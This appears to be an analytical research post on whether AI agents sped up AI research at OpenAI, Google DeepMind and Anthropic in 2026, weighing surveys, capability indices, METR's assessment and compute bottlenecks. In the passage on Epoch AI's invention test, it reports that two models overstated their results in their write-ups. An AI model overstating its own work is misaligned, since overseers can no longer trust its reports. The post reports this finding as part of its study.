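In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This large gap can sound small as a percentage because it is only about 5% of the top score.

How models compare also depends on the choice of tests. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at hacking tasks.

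By December the gap between the best US and Chinese models had widened again. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places on Artificial Analysis' index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. A new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, may explain some of the increase. But the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best US score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

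Chinese models had also lost much of their price advantage. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may lag by up to nine months and points to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading US lab has more than 36 times DeepSeek's compute, far more than the tenfold gap Epoch AI analyzed. If Chinese labs have fallen further behind in compute and also find it harder to copy, we can't tell from the recent widening of the lag which mattered more.

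### What one lab's compute says about its progress

In the two-lab example, A and B soon improve at the same rate. Someone who compared only those rates would conclude that compute has no effect on algorithmic progress, even though quadrupling a lab's compute doubles its discoveries. Comparing the efficiency of the labs' algorithms would be only slightly better. A 1.21-fold lead from four times the compute suggests that efficiency grows with compute to the power of 0.14, while discoveries grow with compute to the power of 0.5. Similar results at the large US labs are therefore weak evidence that compute does little for research.

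Copying also makes the smaller lab's research look more productive than it is. After three years, B uses 32 discoveries but made only 12 of them. Crediting each lab's own compute with every discovery it uses would overstate B's research output by a factor of 2.7, but A's by a factor of only 1.4.

The difference would show if one lab stopped its research. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap between US and Chinese models if US labs slowed down, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. If A stopped, B would have six months of A's discoveries left to copy and would then fall from 12 new discoveries a year to four. If B stopped, A would fall only to eight. To estimate how much a real lab's compute contributes to its own progress, researchers would need to know who found each method first and how long the others took to copy it, but labs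 rarely disclose this.

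## What happened when labs added AI agents to their research staff

Since labs rarely disclose who found what, it may be easier to compare a lab with its own past. In 2026 the frontier labs gave their researchers AI agents that write code, start experiments and check results, and research labor grew much faster than it could have through hiring. Before June, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for about three times as many hours as people worked. If labor drives research, OpenAI's progress should have sped up.

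Comparing a lab's pace at different times avoids some of the problems of comparing it with a rival's. Google's scanned books, the talent of OpenAI's staff and the way each lab shares out its chips change little in six months, so they can't explain a sudden change of pace. The comparison also doesn't require knowing what share of Google's chips DeepMind gets, provided that share stays about the same.

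However, compute grew along with labor. Compute was already growing before the agents arrived and had helped sustain the old pace, so only a sudden increase in 2026 would seriously distort a before-and-after comparison. Outsiders can't easily tell whether one happened. The labs also adopted agents at around the same time, so there is no frontier lab without them to use as a comparison. At OpenAI, security restrictions interrupted some of the training in July and August.

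### OpenAI: inputs, activity and output

The table combines figures from OpenAI's September post with the results it published in November, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Dollar amounts are what outside customers would pay for the same use.

| Measure | March | Mid-August | October |
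|---|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays per human workday | below 1 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Daily agent use, median researcher | – | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, 90th percentile | – | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Unaided success, tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | – | 46% |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | – | 35% |

An agent workday is eight hours of running time, which may accomplish much less than eight hours of a person's work. An agent that watches a training run overnight counts as a full workday even if nothing goes wrong. The dollar figures exaggerate the growth too, since researchers were switching to more expensive models.

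In the November post's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. This suggests they think 60% of the team with agents would do about as much as the whole team without them, which would make each researcher roughly 1.7 times as productive. At 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, each eight-hour agent workday would be worth about one hour of a researcher's time.

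The median respondent would give up only 30% of the team's compute for the same agents. Both answers fit the Cobb-Douglas formula if compute has a weight of about 0.59, between the earlier estimates of 0.4 and two-thirds. With that weight, agents would raise research effort by a factor of 1.23. If every agent workday were worth a full human workday, the factor would be 2.2.

The lower figure depends on answers to a strange question, and respondents may simply dislike the idea of losing 40% of their colleagues. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, objected to a similar survey in an Anthropic risk report because of its sample size, its framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. But the respondents use the agents every day, and their answers suggest that agents are valuable but don't multiply a team's output several times over.

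OpenAI's measures of activity grew at very different rates. In the forum thread *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) reads the November charts as showing that researchers' use of agents, measured in tokens, had grown about tenfold since July. Lines of code per contributor had followed a similar trend, which would naively suggest an eightfold gain in productivity. Experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. They had reached a record in August, but OpenAI warned in September that its available compute had also grown significantly, so agents may not be the only cause of that record.

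Researchers used agents mostly for code at the start of the year, and later also for technical help and for monitoring runs. Some OpenAI teams had held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. The experts can spend those hours improving the systems, but the time saved doesn't itself add new ideas to the company's models.

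The agents' success rates depended heavily on the task. OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October, they succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, though part of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The September post used a different method that included successes with human help, and it found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

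These figures don't measure how good the models became. The November post also tracks OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. On the public index, OpenAI's best score rose by 12.4 points in 2025. By late October 2026 it had risen by at least another 11, a rate of about 13 points a year or slightly more. If agents had doubled OpenAI's pace, its best model would have scored about 176 by then, ten points above the 166 first reported for GPT-6 Astra. Errors in the scores could hide a 1.23-fold speed-up but probably not a doubling.

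### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own data. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI was writing most of DeepMind's production code by October, but the lab's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

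The public index fits that account. DeepMind's best score rose by 18 points in 2025 and by 13 in the first ten months of 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. The small apparent slowdown means little, since a lab's best score depends on when it happens to release a model, but DeepMind's rate of progress clearly didn't double.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a quite different account a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

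The two accounts are compatible if DeepMind's agents improved quickly in the autumn, or if they let the lab finish and release models sooner without making each year's improvement much larger. Kavukcuoglu may also have been speaking imprecisely, or the lab's index may have been too noisy to show a modest effect. I would give more weight to the October account because it rests on a measurement and a lab has little to gain from understating what its own AI can do, though a company worried about regulation might have a reason to.

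### Anthropic's index and the argument over its slope

According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's September 2026 measurements show that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the time people spend on that kind of work. Some of the ratings come from Claude, the system being measured.

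A 26% share doesn't imply any particular speed-up. If agents did that work instantly and people spent the time saved on the rest, the lab would get through its work about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger because agents also help with tasks they don't lead, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking the agents' work.

In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was a speedup of just under two times and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR saw the private version and calculated from one of its main indicators that progress had become 1.97 times as fast.

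Anthropic shared that version as part of a broader study, in which METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's research from the inside. They reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The company evidently takes spillovers seriously, but because of the redactions, outsiders have to judge the conclusion mainly from a single graph.

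That graph shows the scores of released and unreleased models on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Estimates of the speed-up since October 2025 vary a good deal with the method.

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| A one-time jump followed by a steeper slope | 1.63 after the jump |

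Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible reasons for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Only the first reason would mean the main estimate is too high.

The idea of a one-time jump comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). This forum user had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, followed by faster growth. METR had argued against a jump alone. A jump caused by a bigger model would come more from training compute than from faster research, and it would tend to fade from the trend as Anthropic releases more models of the same class.

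The public index shows a smaller change. Anthropic's best score rose by almost 16 points in 2025 and at a rate of at least 19 points a year in the first ten months of 2026, about 1.2 times as fast. This comparison is somewhat biased against METR's estimate, because METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, so the 2025 gain already includes some of it, and because METR also counted unreleased models. Even so, someone looking only at released models would hardly have guessed that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled.

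### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But experiment compute could still have grown faster, since a lab can run many more experiments while its training runs grow at the usual rate.

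If AI did double the pace, it must have multiplied research labor several times over. Cotra (2026) works this out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and bigger training runs. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while training runs grow at the old rate, algorithms have to contribute three units, three times as much as before. If algorithms had originally contributed two-thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

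Better algorithms depend on both research labor and experiment compute. If the two have equal weight, speeding up algorithmic progress without extra compute requires labor to grow by the square of the speed-up. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times, which implies a four- to ninefold increase in labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so that multiple has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for Anthropic in late 2026 is a tenfold increase in labor.

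Informal polls at Anthropic produced estimates as high as 12-fold, which Cotra finds surprisingly consistent with the calculation. METR gave the polls little weight because staff had answered without much thought. OpenAI's survey implied that agents made researchers about 1.7 times as productive. The two companies' best models are fairly close, so a sixfold difference in how much agents help would be odd. Grendel1209 makes a similar point and thinks the OpenAI data should reduce people's confidence in METR's conclusion.

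Anthropic may simply use its agents much better. In a pilot experiment reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR found that one model can help people considerably more than another. It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed only 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, but participants had a single number to improve and did not have to choose which problem to work on.

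nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), proposes that Anthropic's acceleration had little to do with agents. On the public index, the best score began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Most of that acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores didn't bend upwards until late 2025, and the change was about the same size. Each lab has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, and nobody credited the earlier speed-up to agents, which weren't good enough yet. Perhaps large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning simply reached Anthropic a year later.

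One objection is that Anthropic may have reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks, if the hearsay Epoch AI reported is right. But training at full scale needs many more chips than a small reproduction, and Anthropic's compute grew nearly sixfold during 2025. I find nostalgebraist's explanation hard to dismiss without seeing the redacted evidence. Later results could test it, because a new training method that arrives late should produce one bend and then a straight line, as it did at OpenAI, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should make the line bend upwards again.

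### Why activity might outrun progress

Compared with July, OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in the autumn and changed many times as much code, but the company's best scores rose only a little faster than the year before. OpenAI said in September that its overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity. DeepMind's agents wrote most of its code without a significant effect on its index. Even at Anthropic, where progress may have doubled, the agents' share of the work rose much faster than the scores.

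Compute limits, human judgment and delay could each explain the gap. They lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Experiments per researcher | Effect of extra chips | Models released in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little compute | Level off while code keeps growing | Progress speeds up | No faster, unless compute grows faster |
| Too little good judgment | Keep growing, but more of them teach nothing | Small | Faster only if agents get better at choosing |
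| Results take time | Keep growing | No special effect | Clearly faster |

#### Compute

A shortage of chips would explain why the number of experiments at OpenAI leveled off. An agent can write the code for ten experiments in an afternoon, but the cluster may have room to run only two. The survey is further evidence of this, since researchers were less willing to give up compute than to give up colleagues. DeepMind's explanation for Gemini 4 Argon is also consistent with a shortage.

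Still, the number of experiments doesn't measure how much compute they used. If OpenAI's researchers were running the same number of experiments at twice the size, the count would stay flat while they learned more. The new security rules could also have kept the number down after August.

The Anthropic result puts some limit on how severe a compute shortage can be. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, correctly argues that a doubling of progress from extra labor rules out the strong bottlenecks some economists have proposed, but not bottlenecks that begin to matter a bit later. Fairly strong bottlenecks are still possible. With equal weights on labor and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of labor could more than double research effort, which is less than the 2.5-fold increase Cotra's calculation requires. At an elasticity of 0.71, close to the manufacturing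 estimate Epoch AI began with, about 11 times the labor would produce that increase. Cotra and the Anthropic polls suggest a similar increase in labor. The lab would then be almost halfway to its ceiling of a 5.7-fold increase, and another tenfold increase in labor would speed up research by only about 60%.

So even if METR is right that AI doubled Anthropic's pace, compute could become a serious constraint fairly soon. According to Lorica, METR sees no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. Davidson counts this as evidence against another worry, that finding some methods requires ever-larger training runs, but he still thinks compute bottlenecks are plausible.

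#### Judgment

High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output of OpenAI's agents in the September data. In interviews for the November post, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". METR found that AI systems at Anthropic had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. If people still have to choose the questions and interpret the answers, faster coding helps only until those tasks take up all their time.

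In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models can invent training methods. It asked two models to match a method that human researchers had recently developed and that neither model had seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of inventiveness.

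The agents spent a lot on experiments without getting close, so a shortage of chips doesn't easily explain their low scores. However, a few thousand dollars buys only a few thousand H100-hours at the prices Epoch AI has used elsewhere, so the test can't show what agents would discover with a large cluster. The test also compares the agents with a human success. Many people presumably tried to improve training that year, and most didn't invent a method worth testing against. A typical researcher given the same budget might also have recovered only a small part of the gain.

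Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the human experts on TasteVal, which seems to contradict the view that agents lack judgment. But choosing the next experiment is easier when someone else has already set the problem and decided what counts as success. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the two models that failed Epoch AI's test, which could also explain the difference.

Agents also seem to manage much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates, based on models' capability scores, of how long a task they can complete. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length is 33 times that of the tasks OpenAI's agents handle and 41 times that of the tasks Google's handle. Part of the difference could be that researchers give agents vaguer instructions than benchmarks do, leaving gaps that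 a person with good judgment would know how to fill.

The agents also struggle with some engineering, as well as with unaided judgment. Their 25% success rate was for code that serves finished models, a task with a fairly clear goal. So some of the work left to humans is ordinary engineering that agents can't yet do. People may stop being needed for that work sooner than for setting priorities.

A post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tries to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers work from how much more code they produce. The discussion of the post suggests a way to test whether faster coding alone could explain such an increase. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on work that agents can't speed up, and every idea needs a fixed amount of both. Even if coding became instant, they could finish only twice as many ideas and so produce only twice as much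 code. An increase as large as OpenAI's eightfold one would therefore mean that either agents have sped up much of the other work too, or researchers now use far more code for each idea. One comment on Kwa's post leans towards the second explanation and suggests that people test more ideas in code because coding now takes less effort, but find good ones about as often as before.

More output from agents also means more work to check. On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because they relied on an argument undermined by a sign error. A flawed training method can be harder to catch than a flawed proof, since it may seem to work until a large run fails.

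#### Delay

Agents could already have made discoveries that labs haven't yet used in a released model, because an idea takes months to get from a first experiment to a release. METR (2026) calls capability scores a lagging measure for this reason, and dprkay expects a fairly long delay before a new internal model's contributions show up in later models.

OpenAI's two latest models fit this explanation. Interviewees credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for the early training of GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents overtook people in running time only in June, and OpenAI was already testing an Astra model in August, so the agents' busiest months came too late to affect much of GPT-6 Astra. The same explanation would fit the difference between DeepMind's October account and Kavukcuoglu's November interview if the lab's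 first models to benefit from better agents appeared between the two.

Delay can excuse any disappointing result for a while. That explanation would become hard to believe if OpenAI's scores were still rising by only 13 to 15 points a year in late 2027, because a large speed-up should be visible well before then. But if agents help only as much as OpenAI's survey implies, they would add at most about three points a year, and distinguishing that gain from noise might take more than a year of further releases.

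Delay also makes the Anthropic result harder to explain. The acceleration began in October 2025, yet Claude led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026. Agents may have been helping in smaller ways, but if their work takes months to reach a model, they can't have done much to start the acceleration. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025 and credits AI mainly for the current pace. In that case, the other factors must have faded at about the time the contribution from agents grew, since the overall slope barely changed. A one-time gain from reasoning or from a larger class of model could well have run out then, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did.
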